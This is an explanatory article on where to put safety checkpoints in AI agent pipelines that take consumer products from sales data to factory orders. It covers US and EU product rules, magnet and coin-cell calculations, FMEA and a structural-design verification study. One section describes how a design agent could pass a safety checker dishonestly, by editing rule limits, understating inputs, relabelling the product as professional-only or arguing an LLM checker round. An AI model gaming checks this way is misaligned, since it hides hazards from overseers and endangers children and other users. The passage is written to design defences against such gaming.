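# Safety checkpoints for AI agents that design products and order them from factories

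## How agents take a product from sales data to a factory order

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works toward a goal by taking actions such as searching databases, filling in forms and exchanging messages with people. Since 2025, companies have sold agents that do much of the work of a small consumer goods business. Some analyze sales trends and propose a product. Others design it, look for a factory, negotiate the price and prepare the order. Linked in sequence, these agents form an agentic pipeline, which takes a product from market research through design and supplier choice to a factory order with little human action between steps.

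Consumer goods can burn, choke or poison the people who use them. In a traditional company, a buyer, an engineer and a compliance officer all see a design before it goes to a factory, and any of them might notice that a part comes off too easily, even if checking for that is not their job. A one-person business has no such colleagues, but it can have checkpoints, where work cannot continue until a person, a program or an outside body has checked something specified in advance.

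### From a trend to a sale

A hypothetical clip-on reading light runs on a coin cell, the flat round battery in many watches and key fobs. A toddler who gets the battery out and swallows it can suffer severe throat burns within two hours. A 2023 US rule therefore requires the battery compartment on such products to open only with a tool, such as a screwdriver or a coin, or with two separate hand movements at the same time.

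The pipeline begins with a demand signal, which is data that suggest what will sell, such as searches, sales ranks, reviews and social media trends. Suppose an agent finds that searches for book lights are rising and that owners complain the battery is fiddly to change. It passes on the idea of a book light with a battery door that slides open with a thumb, which is the selling point. Dropping the idea at this stage costs nothing. But the easy-opening door is already a danger, and it came from the complaints of customers who had no reason to mention an accident they hadn't had.

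A product brief turns the idea into a page or two on who the light is for, what it should cost, how big it is, what it does and where it will sell. Editing one sentence of the brief can change which legal requirements apply. If the light is for children of 12 or under, US testing rules become much stricter. If the seller adds Germany to the list of markets, European rules apply too. The brief is therefore the earliest point at which anyone can draw up a requirement list, the full set of safety rules and hazards that a product must be checked against. A rule missing from that list will probably stay missing, since later checks tend to work from it.

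The design files and the parts list come next. The files give the shape and dimensions, and the parts list names the battery, the LED, the plastic and the screws. A designer might need an hour to replace the sliding door with one that a screw holds shut, and an agent might need less. Factories often see drawings at this stage to work out a price, which commits nobody to anything. The important step is design release, when a factory receives the design as an instruction to make the product.

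In practice, choosing a supplier and getting quotes happen together. The buyer, or the buyer's agent, sends several factories a request for quotation, which asks what they would charge for a stated quantity made to a stated specification. The factories reply with prices, delivery times and minimum order quantities, and often suggest changes, such as a cheaper plastic or a battery they already stock. Because everything is still easy to change at this stage, the specification can drift during negotiation. If an engineer approves the design files on Monday and a supplier persuades the agent to use a different plastic on Wednesday, the approval no longer covers the product the factory will make.

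The sample is the first version of the light that anyone can hold, drop, leave on overnight or send to a laboratory. It is also the first large expense, because the factory may have to cut a steel mold for a molded plastic part, which can cost thousands of dollars. Changing the battery door at this stage means altering the mold, making another sample and waiting some weeks. The production order comes next and fixes the quantity, price and specification. Once the factory has bought materials and started work, any design fault will be in every unit, and the only options are to rework the lights or scrap them.

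At import, the goods cross the border with their documents, and the seller can still hold them in a warehouse. The listing is the page where buyers see the product. Its words and pictures are easy to change until the sale, so the seller can still add a warning. But a careless picture, such as a photograph of a six-year-old reading by the light, may make a regulator more likely to treat the light as a children's product. After the sale, the lights are in people's homes, and the seller has to ask buyers to return them.

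Ziwei Chen, who leads product marketing for Alibaba's agent service Accio Work, described a small case of this kind to the newsletter aiproem in *From Sourcing Engine to Agentic Commerce with Alibaba's Accio Agent*. A consultant who needed a bronze plaque for the outside of a building paid a designer and sent the design to the factory before finding that the lettering was too small to read. The consultant had to pay the designer again and lost weeks. Later the consultant gave the same job to Accio Work, which asked early on whether the letters should be raised or recessed and recommended a height for each. This is a salesperson's anecdote about a person's mistake, not an agent's, and an illegible plaque injures nobody. Still, the error would have been free to fix before the design went to the factory and was expensive to fix afterward, and the same would be true of a weak battery door.

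### Where the person clicks

Alibaba runs some of the largest online marketplaces in the world, including Alibaba.com, which connects factories with business buyers. In November 2024 the company launched Accio, an AI search engine for finding suppliers. In August 2025 it added Accio Agent, which was meant to carry out tasks as well as search.

ChannelX's *Alibaba release Agentic AI powered Accio Agent for Global Trade* describes how the agent takes a product concept to suppliers. The user types in the concept, and Accio Agent returns a development plan with market insights, regulatory guidelines and design specifications. Once the user approves the plan, the agent vets suppliers, prepares requests for quotation in bulk, compares the options and returns what Alibaba calls a production-ready roadmap. The user then clicks to send inquiries to sellers on Alibaba.com. After entering the concept,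 the user therefore acts twice before sellers receive an inquiry. Alibaba says the agent automates 70% of the manual work and was trained on a billion product listings and 50 million supplier profiles.

The first approval covers the market research, the regulatory guidance and the design together, and the user must accept or reject them as a whole. A careful user could check the guidance line by line against the specifications, but the software would proceed in the same way if a hurried user approved the plan because the profit margin looked good. Nothing in the published workflow makes the next step depend on anyone having checked a particular safety requirement. The approval is therefore a checkpoint for the business decision, but at most it gives the user an opportunity to check safety.

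Alibaba also describes the agent as weighing trade-offs "such as quality versus cost or innovation versus compliance". This is marketing copy, so it is weak evidence of how the agent works. But a product must meet legal requirements regardless of other goals, and a system that treated the coin-cell rule as one consideration among several would be wrong in principle.

Kashyap Kompella, an analyst at the research firm RPA2AI, told TechTarget in *Alibaba unveils Accio Agent for global trade* that Accio Agent combined specialized search and structured reasoning with "limited execution". Kompella added that full automation would raise further questions, including who is liable and who a decision should be attributed to.

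Agents have since become less limited in what they can execute. Accio Work, which Alibaba International (2026) announced in March 2026, assembles a group of agents for each goal, with separate agents for analysis, creative work and logistics. Together they handle market analysis, design, sourcing and running the shop. The agents use consumer trends and transaction records from Alibaba's own marketplaces, so the demand data and the supplier list come from the same company. They can also request quotes and negotiate over several rounds.

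Alibaba's launch announcement lists sales tax filings, tax refunds and customs documents for more than 100 markets under the heading "Automated Compliance", but it doesn't list product safety. Accio Work may well give safety advice when a user asks, and the plaque story suggests that it offers some design advice unprompted. But a founder who reads that compliance is automatic could easily think that this covers the safety of the battery door.

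Alibaba International says that high-stakes actions involving money or access to files need the user's explicit consent. Chen told aiproem that the agent can create an order and the user can click through to the checkout page, but the agent will not check out. The software has more freedom with selling tasks. Chen described a shopkeeper selling baby bedding or baby clothes who gave Accio Work a task just before an hour's drive. By the end of the drive, it had rebuilt the shop's size guide so that AI search tools could read it. A size guide is little cause for concern, but the same arrangement could be used for an age recommendation, which is a safety statement.

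In July 2026 Alibaba.com added a sourcing toolkit to Accio Work, and most of its features cover the steps between the design and the order. According to Digital Commerce 360, the buyer enters a target price, a delivery time and specifications. The agent then finds matching suppliers and messages several at once, day and night. It follows up on unanswered questions, collects missing details and uses one factory's best terms to bargain with the others. It negotiates price, sample costs, production times, minimum quantities and shipping terms. The user must approve pricing, commercial terms and purchase orders before they go out, and must separately confirm payments.

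The founder's approvals on that list are all commercial. Alibaba says the agent can "refine requirements as conversations evolve", and aiproem lists materials among the things that Accio Work negotiates. Purchasing departments treat materials as a price term, but the choice of material also affects safety, because some materials burn, crack or contain lead. The purchase order that reaches the founder in the morning may therefore describe a slightly different product from the one in the brief. The founder would have to compare the two documents to notice, and an approval screen for prices and terms gives no particular reason to do that.

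Changes also reach suppliers faster than they used to. *The Sourcing Tool That Works While You Sleep*, a promotional article in Retail TouchPoints, gives the example of a sample that has to go from 180 grams to 200. The toolkit sends the new figure to every supplier under consideration at once. If somebody spots the sliding battery door at this point, every factory can have the correction within minutes instead of after a week of emails, but a mistake can spread just as quickly.

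It is hard to say how many businesses work like this. Alibaba International claimed more than 10 million monthly users across all of Accio in March 2026, before Accio Work had opened. Far fewer pay. That August, the company told analysts that over 50,000 merchants were paying for Accio Work, according to 程子姣 in *阿里国际智能体已有超5万付费商家，能力正式向国内电商开放* (2026). Alibaba is trying to widen access. In November it made the automatic mode of a related tool, Accio Sourcing Expert, free to small European firms, but EconoTimes noted in *Alibaba.com Makes Accio Sourcing Expert Free in Auto Mode for European SMEs* (2026) that the company did not specify which countries or for how long.

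Factories are getting the software too. In October 2026, Alibaba's domestic wholesale platform, 1688, opened Accio to its more than 100 million yearly buyers and over a million factories, the newspaper 新快报 reported in *百万源头工厂开始用AI管全盘生意，1688全面接入Accio* (2026). Those figures count everyone with access, not actual users. Alibaba.com's *From B2B to A2A* (2026) had already announced that trade between businesses was becoming trade between agents, though it was promoting a pitch competition with a million dollars in prizes and may have overstated the change. If the claim proves right, there will also be no person at the factory who might question an unsafe design, such as a battery door that a child can open.

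Everful, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, uses agents to spot products that are gaining popularity, find and assess factories, and handle the correspondence on every order. Everful then ships the goods itself, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Everful raises $48.5M for AI agents that source products from factories*. Retailers can buy stock wholesale, have single items sent straight to their customers, or order custom products in small quantities. Everful says it ships more than 5 million items a month to over 60 countries and works with more than 30,000 factories. EconoTimes, in *Everful Raises $48.5 Million to Expand AI Retail Sourcing* (2026), also reports the company's claim of a 20-million-item catalog and its plan for a "world model" that links demand, factories and delivery.

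Everful inspects factories and handles the goods, so someone could at least open a box and look at the product. But Everful uses its inspections to score factories on quality, which usually means how well the product matches the specification. A first-rate factory will make the reading light with the sliding battery door exactly as specified, and every unit will be dangerous. Neither Stanciuc nor EconoTimes describes a step at which anyone checks a custom design against safety rules before the order goes in.

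None of these systems runs from trend to sale with no person at all. Somebody approves a plan, or a price, or a payment.

### The rules, the roles and the papers

Mandatory and voluntary standards both apply to a product like the reading light. A mandatory standard is a safety requirement that the law imposes on a class of products. A voluntary standard is a specification from a standards body, such as ASTM International or UL in the United States. It is not law, but regulators and courts often judge products against it. A voluntary standard can also become mandatory. The federal government adopted the UL standard that contains the coin-cell requirement as a binding rule, and the main American toy standard, from ASTM, became law in a similar way. In the European Union, the law typically states a goal, and a product that follows the recognized European standard is presumed to meet it. EU law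 also requires every consumer product to be safe, whether or not a specific standard exists for it.

The factory has safety duties, but it may be on another continent, where a regulator can't in practice enforce them. US consumer product law therefore counts anyone who imports a product as its manufacturer, so the importer has many of the maker's legal duties. EU law treats a business as the manufacturer if it has a product designed or made and sells it under its own name. It also forbids the sale of a product unless a business established in the EU has taken responsibility for it.

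If a founder uses the two clicks in Accio Agent to approve a plan and order 500 reading lights under a new brand name, then brings them into the United States, the founder legally becomes their manufacturer. The agent has no legal role. A person who has never read a safety standard can now take on a manufacturer's duties in an evening, and the only mention of those duties may have been a paragraph of regulatory guidance in a plan the person approved for other reasons.

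Under US consumer product safety law, a distributor is a business that receives or holds goods for sale or delivery, and it has reporting and recall duties. There has been litigation over whether a marketplace such as Amazon is a distributor, and so has these duties, when it stores and ships other sellers' goods.

The main document is the certificate of compliance, in which the maker or importer declares, based on tests, that a product meets the rules that apply to it. In the United States, the importer of a reading light for adults can base the certificate on its own testing program. For a children's product, the tests must come from a third-party laboratory, independent of the maker and the seller, that the regulator has accepted. The EU's version for toys, electrical equipment and several other classes of product is a declaration of conformity, together with the CE mark on the product.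 For many goods, the maker carries out the assessment alone. Both documents are issued by a business that stands to profit from the sale, and no official in the United States or the EU approves an ordinary consumer product before it goes on the market.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency that Congress created in 1972, regulates toys, furniture, appliances and most other household goods in the United States. Other agencies handle cars, food and medicines. The CPSC writes mandatory standards, collects injury reports and can seek fines. Makers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell it promptly when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Its best-known tool is the recall, an effort to get a dangerous product out of use through refund, repair, replacement or disposal. The CPSC usually negotiates a recall with the company. If the company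 refuses or never answers, the agency can start a slow legal proceeding and can also issue a unilateral warning, which alerts the public without the seller's agreement.

A recall can come after a product has already injured people. CPSC's *Olight Ecommerce Technology Recalls Flashlights Due to Burn Hazard* covers an ordinary product from before these agents existed. Stores sold the flashlights from November 2019 to November 2021. By the time of the notice, the company had received 127 reports of them turning on by accident and overheating. Twenty-two of the reports involved burns, three of which the owners described as second-degree. Owners could get a replacement or a refund in store credit.

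In the EU, authorities in each member country test goods, order them off the market and require recalls. The European Commission runs Safety Gate, the alert system that connects these authorities. When one country's authorities find a dangerous product other than food or medicine, they post an alert that identifies it, describes the risk and states what they have done. Authorities elsewhere can then look for the product in their own shops and ports. Safety Gate itself cannot order a recall. In both Europe and America, an injured buyer can also sue under product liability, the duty to compensate people injured by a defective product. The prospect of paying compensation may persuade a business to check its designs beforehand, if it expects to still be operating when a claim is made.

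### Four places for a checkpoint

Proposals differ on where to put a checkpoint that would stop a dangerous reading light from reaching a buyer. One is to have software inside the pipeline compare every brief, design and supplier's change with the requirement list, and block the next step if anything fails. Another is to require an engineer's approval at design release, before any factory is told to make the product. A third is to have an independent laboratory test the finished product before import or sale, since a test can show directly whether a battery door stays shut. A fourth is to put legal duties on marketplaces and importers, which have money and a local address, and let them decide which checks they need to avoid paying for injuries.

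## The case for automated safety checks inside the pipeline

People who favor automated checks first point to speed. An agent negotiating overnight may revise a specification a dozen times, and any revision can reintroduce a hazard. A person has time to approve one version, perhaps two, while a program can check every design again after every change at almost no cost.

*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about factories. The models behind industrial agents give somewhat random outputs, and an error that no reliable check catches before execution can damage equipment or halt production. A dangerous toy hurts someone outside the factory, after it has been made, so the factory is even less likely to notice.

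The other argument is that a safety fix costs less before anyone has ordered a mold, because it only means editing a file. In *Toward Knowledge-Guided AI for Inverse Design in Manufacturing*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue that if an engineer can write a constraint as a limit or a formula, it should be part of the problem statement from the start, so that the software never explores designs that break it. They are discussing machine settings and mold shapes, but a limit on magnet strength has the same form. An agent that has this limit before it starts designing may never propose a magnet that is too strong, and the safety check only has to catch any unsafe designs that remain.

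### A desk toy goes through the check

Suppose an agent proposes a magnetic desk toy. A coin battery in the base powers an LED, and the buyer builds shapes on top from a few dozen loose magnetic balls, each 5 millimeters across. According to the brief, the toy is for office workers who fidget. Reviews of rival products suggest that stronger magnets sell better.

If a child swallows two of the balls, they can attract each other through the wall of the intestine and kill the tissue between them. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) reports five deaths from swallowed magnets in the United States between November 2005 and January 2021, and about 2,400 emergency room cases a year from 2017 through 2021. The coin cell is as dangerous here as in the reading light. Both hazards led to recalls in 2026. CPSC's *ABC Trading Recalls Light-Up Children’s Toys* is about batteries that children could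 swallow, and its *CHE-US Recalls Magnetic Robot Toys*, from late that year, is about magnets. These notices don't provide evidence about agents.

The check begins by classifying the product. A program reads the brief, the parts list and any draft sales copy to determine whether the product contains loose or separable magnets, whether it is for entertainment, jewelry, mental stimulation or stress relief, whether it holds a coin battery, and who will use it. The first two answers bring the toy under the federal magnet rule, 16 CFR 1262, which gives desk toys as an example of what it covers. The coin-cell rule, 16 CFR 1263, also applies because of the battery. The toy standard, ASTM F963, does not apply as long as the product is for adults.

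The program then builds the requirement list. Each entry needs a rule number, a version and a date, because a rule can change between design and production. The battery rule, for example, is based on UL 4200A, a standard from 2023, and UL told the CPSC of a revision in August 2026. According to the CPSC's *Notice of Availability and Request for Comment* (2026), the revision becomes law 180 days after UL's notification, in late January or February 2027, unless the agency rejects it within 90 days. An agent that designs the desk toy in December for production in March may therefore need to follow a version that isn't yet in force.

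Next, the program turns each entry into a test on the design files. For the magnets, this is arithmetic. The rule covers any loose magnet that fits entirely inside the small parts cylinder, a gauge a little over 3 centimeters wide that stands in for a small child's throat. A 5-millimeter ball obviously fits. It must then have a flux index below 50. The flux index is the square of the magnetic field at the magnet's surface, in kilogauss, multiplied by the area of the magnet's pole, in square millimeters. For a ball, the area is that of a slice through the middle. With a surface field of 3.5 kilogauss:

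Area = π × 2.5² ≈ 19.6 mm²

Flux index = 3.5² × 19.6 ≈ 240 kG² mm²

The ball is almost five times over the limit, and this estimate is low. CPSC staff measured values between 300 and 400 for neodymium balls of this size, the most common size in swallowing cases.

A useful checker returns the calculated value, the limit and some indication of how to change the design. Because the index depends on the square of the magnet's surface field, weakening the magnet lowers it quickly. A 5-millimeter ball passes below about 1.6 kilogauss. If the agent switches to a ferrite ball with a surface field of 1.2 kilogauss, the index falls to about 28, and only one line in the parts list changes. The designer could also use magnets too big for the cylinder, or secure them so that they can't come loose. The product need not cost more, since the CPSC found that magnet products that met the limit sold for about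 the same price as those that didn't.

Some evidence suggests that this limit matters. In 2014 the CPSC set nearly the same limit for magnet sets, and a court struck that rule down in November 2016. Emergency rooms treated an estimated 2,300 magnet cases a year before the rule, 1,300 a year from 2014 through 2016, and 2,400 a year afterward. Other things changed over the decade, but a fall and a rebound at those dates are hard to attribute to chance. Although people designed those products, a magnet specified by an agent would do the same harm inside a child.

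If any test fails, the program blocks release. The tool that sends files to a factory or issues a purchase order works only with a pass for exactly those files. The pass can include a digital fingerprint of the design, a short code that changes if anything in the files changes. Suppose the factory offers to replace the ferrite balls with neodymium ones it has in stock, at no extra charge. A negotiating agent would probably accept this as an upgrade. But the new parts list no longer matches the fingerprint, so the check runs again, the index returns to 240, and the order stops.

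Finally, the program logs which version of each rule it applied, which files it read, where it got the magnet's field strength, what the result was and whether anyone overrode it. If an engineer later finds a mistake in the magnet test, they can use the log to identify every product that passed because of it.

### What a program can settle

A calculated flux index is more reliable for rejecting a magnet design far above the limit of 50 than for approving one below it. The magnet rule requires someone to measure at least one magnet of each shape and size from the product, so a calculation from the design files can only predict the result. A design calculated at 240 would fail any measurement, so it is safe to block. A design calculated at 45 could also fail. CPSC staff tested sets of 2.5-millimeter balls, which sellers sometimes advertise as being under the limit. The balls typically were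 under it, but many of the sets failed because at least one ball measured 50 or more. That variation arises in manufacturing and doesn't appear in the design files. A sensible program would therefore set its blocking threshold well below 50 and leave close calls to a laboratory.

The battery rule is more mixed. CPSC's *Button Cell and Coin Battery* sets out the rule's requirements for the door, the enclosure and the warnings. The work of checking the desk toy against this rule and the magnet limit, and of deciding who the product is for, divides roughly as follows.

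| Requirement | What a program can do with the files | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Loose magnets have a flux index below 50 | Compute the index from size and field strength | Measure real magnets, which vary |
| The battery door opens only with a tool or with two independent hand movements at once | Find the screw or the double latch in the model | Try the door by hand |
| The battery stays enclosed through use and abuse tests | Flag thin walls and weak clips, or simulate a drop | Test a sample |
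| Warnings appear on the packaging, in the instructions and, if practicable, on the product | Confirm that the wording is there | Judge whether the product has room for it |
| The product suits its intended age group | Flag words, colors and pictures that suggest children | Weigh all the evidence together |

A program is weakest at the abuse test, because whether the door survives a fall depends on the plastic, the molding and how tightly a worker turned the screw. Simulation can reject a clearly inadequate design early, but it can't show that the doors the factory makes will hold.

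### Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

A design agent whose goal is to get a sellable product to a factory can respond to a failed check by redesigning the product, but there are easier ways to pass. If the agent can write to the rule file, it can raise the limit from 50 to 500. If it supplies the inputs, it can understate the magnetic field or describe the loose balls as glued down.

Some of the shortcuts look almost legitimate. The magnet rule exempts products sold solely to educators, researchers, professionals or industrial users for their work. An agent could add "for professional use only" to the brief, which would remove the requirement from the list without changing the magnets. This can happen without malice, because software that searches for any edit that turns a fail into a pass will tend to find changes of wording, which are easy to make and preserve the product's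 selling point.

A checker that is itself a language model has a further weakness if it reads the design agent's explanations, because a persuasive argument that only adults will handle the toy might change its verdict. Ordinary code that multiplies 12.25 by 19.6 gets about 240 regardless of the explanation.

The design agent should not be able to edit the rules or the limits. The checker should measure dimensions from the drawing itself and take the magnet's strength from the supplier's data sheet, without going through the agent. Any change to what the product is or who it is for should need approval from outside the agent. These measures don't protect against the owner of the business, who can probably switch off the checks if they become annoying, and nothing in a purely internal system prevents that.

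### A trial on beams, trusses and frames

The clearest measurement of what such a checker adds comes from structural engineering. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (2026), Luo, Lin and colleagues had language model agents design simple structures to Chinese building codes. In earlier experiments, models that reviewed their own reasoning without any outside signal had improved little and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Luo and colleagues therefore used two ordinary programs, which the model could not influence, to determine whether a design passed.

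One agent turns a plain-language request into dimensions and materials. A finite element solver, which divides a structure into small pieces and computes how each responds to a load, then calculates the sag and stress. A code checker compares the results with fixed limits. For example, a beam supported at each end may sag by at most 1/250 of its span. If the design breaks a limit, the checker returns the actual value, the limit and the size of the excess. The model then gets a specific instruction, such as to deepen the beam and not shrink it. It has up to ten attempts. A second loop adjusts designs that meet the code but score poorly on qualities such as safety margin or material use, and each new version goes back through the solver.

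The August 2026 study used 44 cases across five types of structure. Luo and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler ones: a single prompt to the model, one agent with all the tools, and the team of five agents with both loops switched off. Each of the three produced designs that met the code 56.8% of the time. With the loops on, designs met the code 98.6% of the time over 440 runs. Adding agents and tools made no measurable difference to compliance until a failed check forced a redesign. On a subset of nine cases, removing only the code-repair loop cut compliance from 100% to 71.1%.

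The check was also fast enough to keep up with the agents. An average task took about two minutes of computing and cost less than one US cent in model fees. Compliance stayed at 100% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the underlying model, DeepSeek V4, but this test covered only five cases, and Luo and colleagues do not treat it as proof that the choice of model is irrelevant.

The researchers set the model's randomness to zero, so repeated runs gave essentially the same design, and the 56.8% amounts to 25 of the 44 cases. Without the loop, all 20 of the simplest beams passed, as did five of the nine beams that run over several supports, but none of the 15 trusses and frames. The loop helped with the harder structures, where the model's first design was too weak.

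About six of the 440 runs still failed, and all of them involved frames. The loop could thicken the members of a frame but couldn't rearrange them, and some frames started with the wrong layout. The system marked these designs as failed and left the decision to an engineer. A pipeline with no engineer would have to treat the same result as a hard stop. The desk toy could have this problem too. An agent can weaken the magnets, but if nobody wants the toy without strong loose magnets, the right fix is to drop the concept.

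The 98.6% figure warrants some caution. The same checker guided the repairs and marked the results, so the figure means only that designs passed the checks the program ran. Luo and colleagues leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work and describe the system as an assistant to a qualified engineer, who has the final say.

On average, the lowest safety factor in a design, roughly the ratio of the load the structure can bear to the load it has to carry, fell from about 10.4 to 6.7 once the loops were on, while the designs used 5.8% less material. A factor of 6.7 is still comfortable, but software that optimizes against a written limit will tend to use up any margin above it. In a consumer product, that margin may protect against something no rule covers. For example, an extra millimeter of plastic may keep a toy's battery door shut when the toy falls down the stairs.

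### Why a desk toy is harder than a beam

Beams suit this method unusually well. The physics is old and reliable, the building code gives the permitted sag as a fraction of the span, and someone has already established that the object is a beam before the solver runs. In the version for real users, a person checks and confirms a preview of the spans, supports and loads before the analysis starts. The analysis then doesn't depend on who buys the beam or how a salesperson describes it.

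Consumer goods have fewer explicit limits, and many of their dangers come from what people do with them. Lee and colleagues expect that expert judgment will still have to guide the work where physical models are incomplete or constraints depend heavily on context. Both conditions apply when a toddler plays with a desk toy. Even the wording of an advertisement can affect which rules apply to a product. Engineering benchmarks can test how well current models find and apply product standards, but that is a separate question.

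Suppose the desk toy has passed its safety check at design release. It has ferrite balls and a screw in the battery door, and its brief specifies adult users. Three weeks later, another agent finds that parents are buying similar sets and adds "great for kids" to the sales page. The design files haven't changed, so a check that runs only at design release will miss the new claim.

US law defines a children's product as one designed or intended primarily for children 12 or younger. CPSC's *Children's Products* lists four factors that decide this: the maker's statement of the intended use, if reasonable; how the packaging and advertising present the product; what consumers commonly take it to be; and the agency's guidelines on what suits each age. Advertising counts whether it names children or only shows them. A label reading "ages 14 and up" would not override the new sales line, because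 a label has to match how people can be expected to use the product. The desk toy's bright colors and high play value also suggest that it is for children.

Marketing a product as "great for kids" is strong evidence that it is a children's product, though not enough to decide the question alone. The CPSC urges sellers who are unsure to meet the children's rules, in which case the seller would need third-party tests and a Children's Product Certificate.

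The same three words can also make the product legally a toy, meaning any object "designed, manufactured, or marketed as a plaything for children under 14". The age limits differ, so a plaything aimed only at 13-year-olds is a toy but not a children's product. Toys must meet ASTM F963. CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) made the 2023 edition mandatory in April 2024. The agency sometimes adds its own requirements, as it did for inflatable neck floats in *Mandatory Toy Safety Standards* (2025).

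The move changes little for the magnets. Toys that fall under ASTM F963 are exempt from the magnet rule, but the toy standard also treats a small magnet with a flux index of 50 or more as hazardous. Either way, the ferrite balls pass and the original neodymium ones fail.

The battery door may face a weaker rule if the product is a toy. A toy that meets the battery requirements of ASTM F963 is exempt from the coin-cell rule. In the Federal Register's *Safety Standard for Toys* (2024), the CPSC judged those requirements inadequate and less stringent than the rule for other products, and proposed to strengthen them. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) withdrew four other proposals but not this one. Wording on a sales page that makes a product count as a toy can therefore trigger compulsory laboratory testing while replacing the battery rule with a weaker one. A cautious program would keep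 both battery rules on the list and apply whichever is stricter at each point.

If the agent had written "great for toddlers", the loose balls would have failed the small parts rule regardless of their magnetic strength. The rule bans toys for children under three that contain pieces small enough to choke on. The version in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, counts advertising as evidence of the intended age.

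Supporters of automated checks can answer much of this by rerunning the check on the sales page's words and pictures whenever the page changes. The check can easily spot the word "kids", but it is harder to decide how to treat a photograph of the toy on a classroom desk or a cartoon cat on the box. The regulation, as printed in the Federal Register (2010), says that classification depends on facts that may be unique to each product and must proceed case by case. A seller who can't decide may ask the CPSC's compliance office how its staff would classify the product, but the agent would have to wait for a reply, and the Commission can overrule its staff.

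## The case for an engineer's approval before the factory gets the design

Checking a design against written rules can find only the hazards those rules cover. Supporters of requiring an engineer's approval think this misses too many of the hazards that injure users. They argue that someone who knows how products fail must examine each design for anything that could hurt a person, whether or not a rule mentions it. They also want that reviewer to be accountable, with their name on the record and consequences for a careless review.

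The engineer's review comes at design release because the design is then complete enough to judge and still cheap to change. Nobody can tell whether a hinge will trap a finger, for example, before a drawing exists.

Some developers of design agents also want human review. In a job advertisement for a mechanical engineer to design and prototype motors, OpenAI asks for applicants interested in using AI to cut repetitive work, "with careful engineering review". Luo and colleagues take the same position on the design of beams and frames.

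### A folding stool under review

Suppose an agent designs a folding stool for campers, with a hard plastic seat, two hinged steel leg frames, rubber feet, and a spring catch that holds the legs open. Owners of rival stools complain that the catch is stiff, so the agent specifies a softer spring. A program calculates that the legs can carry 120 kilograms and passes them. The United States has a mandatory standard for children's folding stools, covering trapped fingers and sudden collapse, but no equivalent federal rule for adults' stools. This stool is for adults, according to the brief, so its list of requirements is short.

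The engineer first considers how people will use the stool. The brief describes one adult sitting on it, but in a kitchen someone will stand on it to reach a cupboard, and at a campsite a child will try to fold it. Engineers call this foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the maker doesn't intend but can expect from ordinary people. A person stepping onto the stool puts their whole weight on one edge, which can tip it over even though its legs are easily strong enough. The strength calculation doesn't reveal this risk.

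Next comes a hazard analysis. One common method is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, which goes through a product part by part. For each part the engineer writes down how it could fail, what would happen to the user and why the failure might occur. The engineer then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely. Detection is how hard it would be to notice the fault before the product is sold, so a 10 means that the maker would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three gives a risk priority number. With invented but plausible scores, three parts of the stool might look like this:

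| Part | How it could fail | Effect on the user | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring catch | Doesn't close fully, because the spring is weak | Stool folds under the sitter | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 |
| Leg tube | Cracks at the rivet hole after months of use | Leg gives way | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Rubber foot | Works loose | Stool slides on a smooth floor | 6 | 6 | 3 | 108 |

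The catch has the highest risk priority number because of its soft spring, which was meant to please customers. The engineer might ask for a catch that clicks when it closes and that the sitter's weight pushes further shut. A fall would be just as bad, so severity stays at 8, but if occurrence drops to 2 and detection to 3, the number falls to 48.

Multiplying the scores can rank a minor failure above a deadly one. A failure that kills (10) but is rare (2) and easy to spot (2) scores 40, while a scratch in the paint (2) that is fairly common (5) and fairly hard to spot (5) scores 50. In 2019, the car industry's joint FMEA handbook replaced the multiplication with a table that gives the most weight to severity. A sensible reviewer likewise looks at every severe failure, whatever its total score.

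FMEA can also miss hazards that arise when no part fails, because it starts from a part going wrong. When somebody folds the stool, the leg frame swings past the underside of the seat like a scissor blade and can crush a fingertip, even though every part is working as designed. The engineer is more likely to find this hazard by thinking about the child at the campsite. The fix is to make the gap between the frame and the seat either too narrow for a finger to enter or too wide to crush one.

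The engineer also has to check the requirement list. The brief is for an adults' stool, but the drawing shows a seat 28 centimeters off the ground with a frog's face on it. If the engineer judges it to be a children's stool, the children's standard belongs on the list. The founder could instead raise the seat and remove the frog's face.

At the end, the engineer signs or refuses. Like a pass from a checking program, the signature should cover one exact version of the files and the requirement list, and no order should go out without it. The engineer can also sign with conditions, such as a test of the catch on the first sample. If a supplier later offers thinner steel tube, the engineer has to review the design again, though perhaps only the legs.

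Most US states let manufacturers design products without a licensed engineer, so anyone proposing this checkpoint would have to say who is competent to approve a design. Someone who has spent ten years on furniture hardware may know little about lithium batteries.

A founder who approves a plan in Accio Agent works from the agent's own account of it. If the agent never considered whether the stool could injure someone's fingers, its account won't mention that risk, and the founder could read all of it without learning of the problem. The engineer works from the drawing instead. The founder's click records that somebody agreed to the plan, but not what they looked at. The engineer has to produce a hazard table that a colleague, a regulator or a court can read later, and would find it hard to explain an empty one.

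### OpenAI's device

A recent OpenAI project gives some idea of what reviewers find when an agent has done nearly all of the design work. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* (November 3, 2026) describes a device that the company's hardware team designed with its GPT-6 Astra model. The device lets its owner talk to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI tested whether Astra could create a device without any person directly editing the design. OpenAI wanted to see how well the model works with images as well as text and how well it operates other software. OpenAI used the model to decide what the device needed to do. Astra then developed its appearance, drawing on games, toys and OpenAI's recent collaboration with the keyboard maker Work Louder. It designed the case and the internal structure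 that holds the components in place, chose the electronic parts, and laid out the circuit board to fit the space inside. Finally, it designed the user interface and produced the connection to Codex and the firmware, the software built into the device.

Two members of the hardware team ran this as a side project and had a design in less than a week. A contract manufacturer (a factory that makes goods to other companies' designs) then produced a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

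The device still needed several rounds of review and revision before production. According to 凤凰网科技, Astra had not always fully considered what the manufacturer could make, the tolerances, or the details workers must get right in assembly. A tolerance is the amount by which a real part may differ from its drawing. If a drawing calls for a 6-millimeter peg in a 6-millimeter hole and doesn't allow for variation, some of the pegs won't go in.

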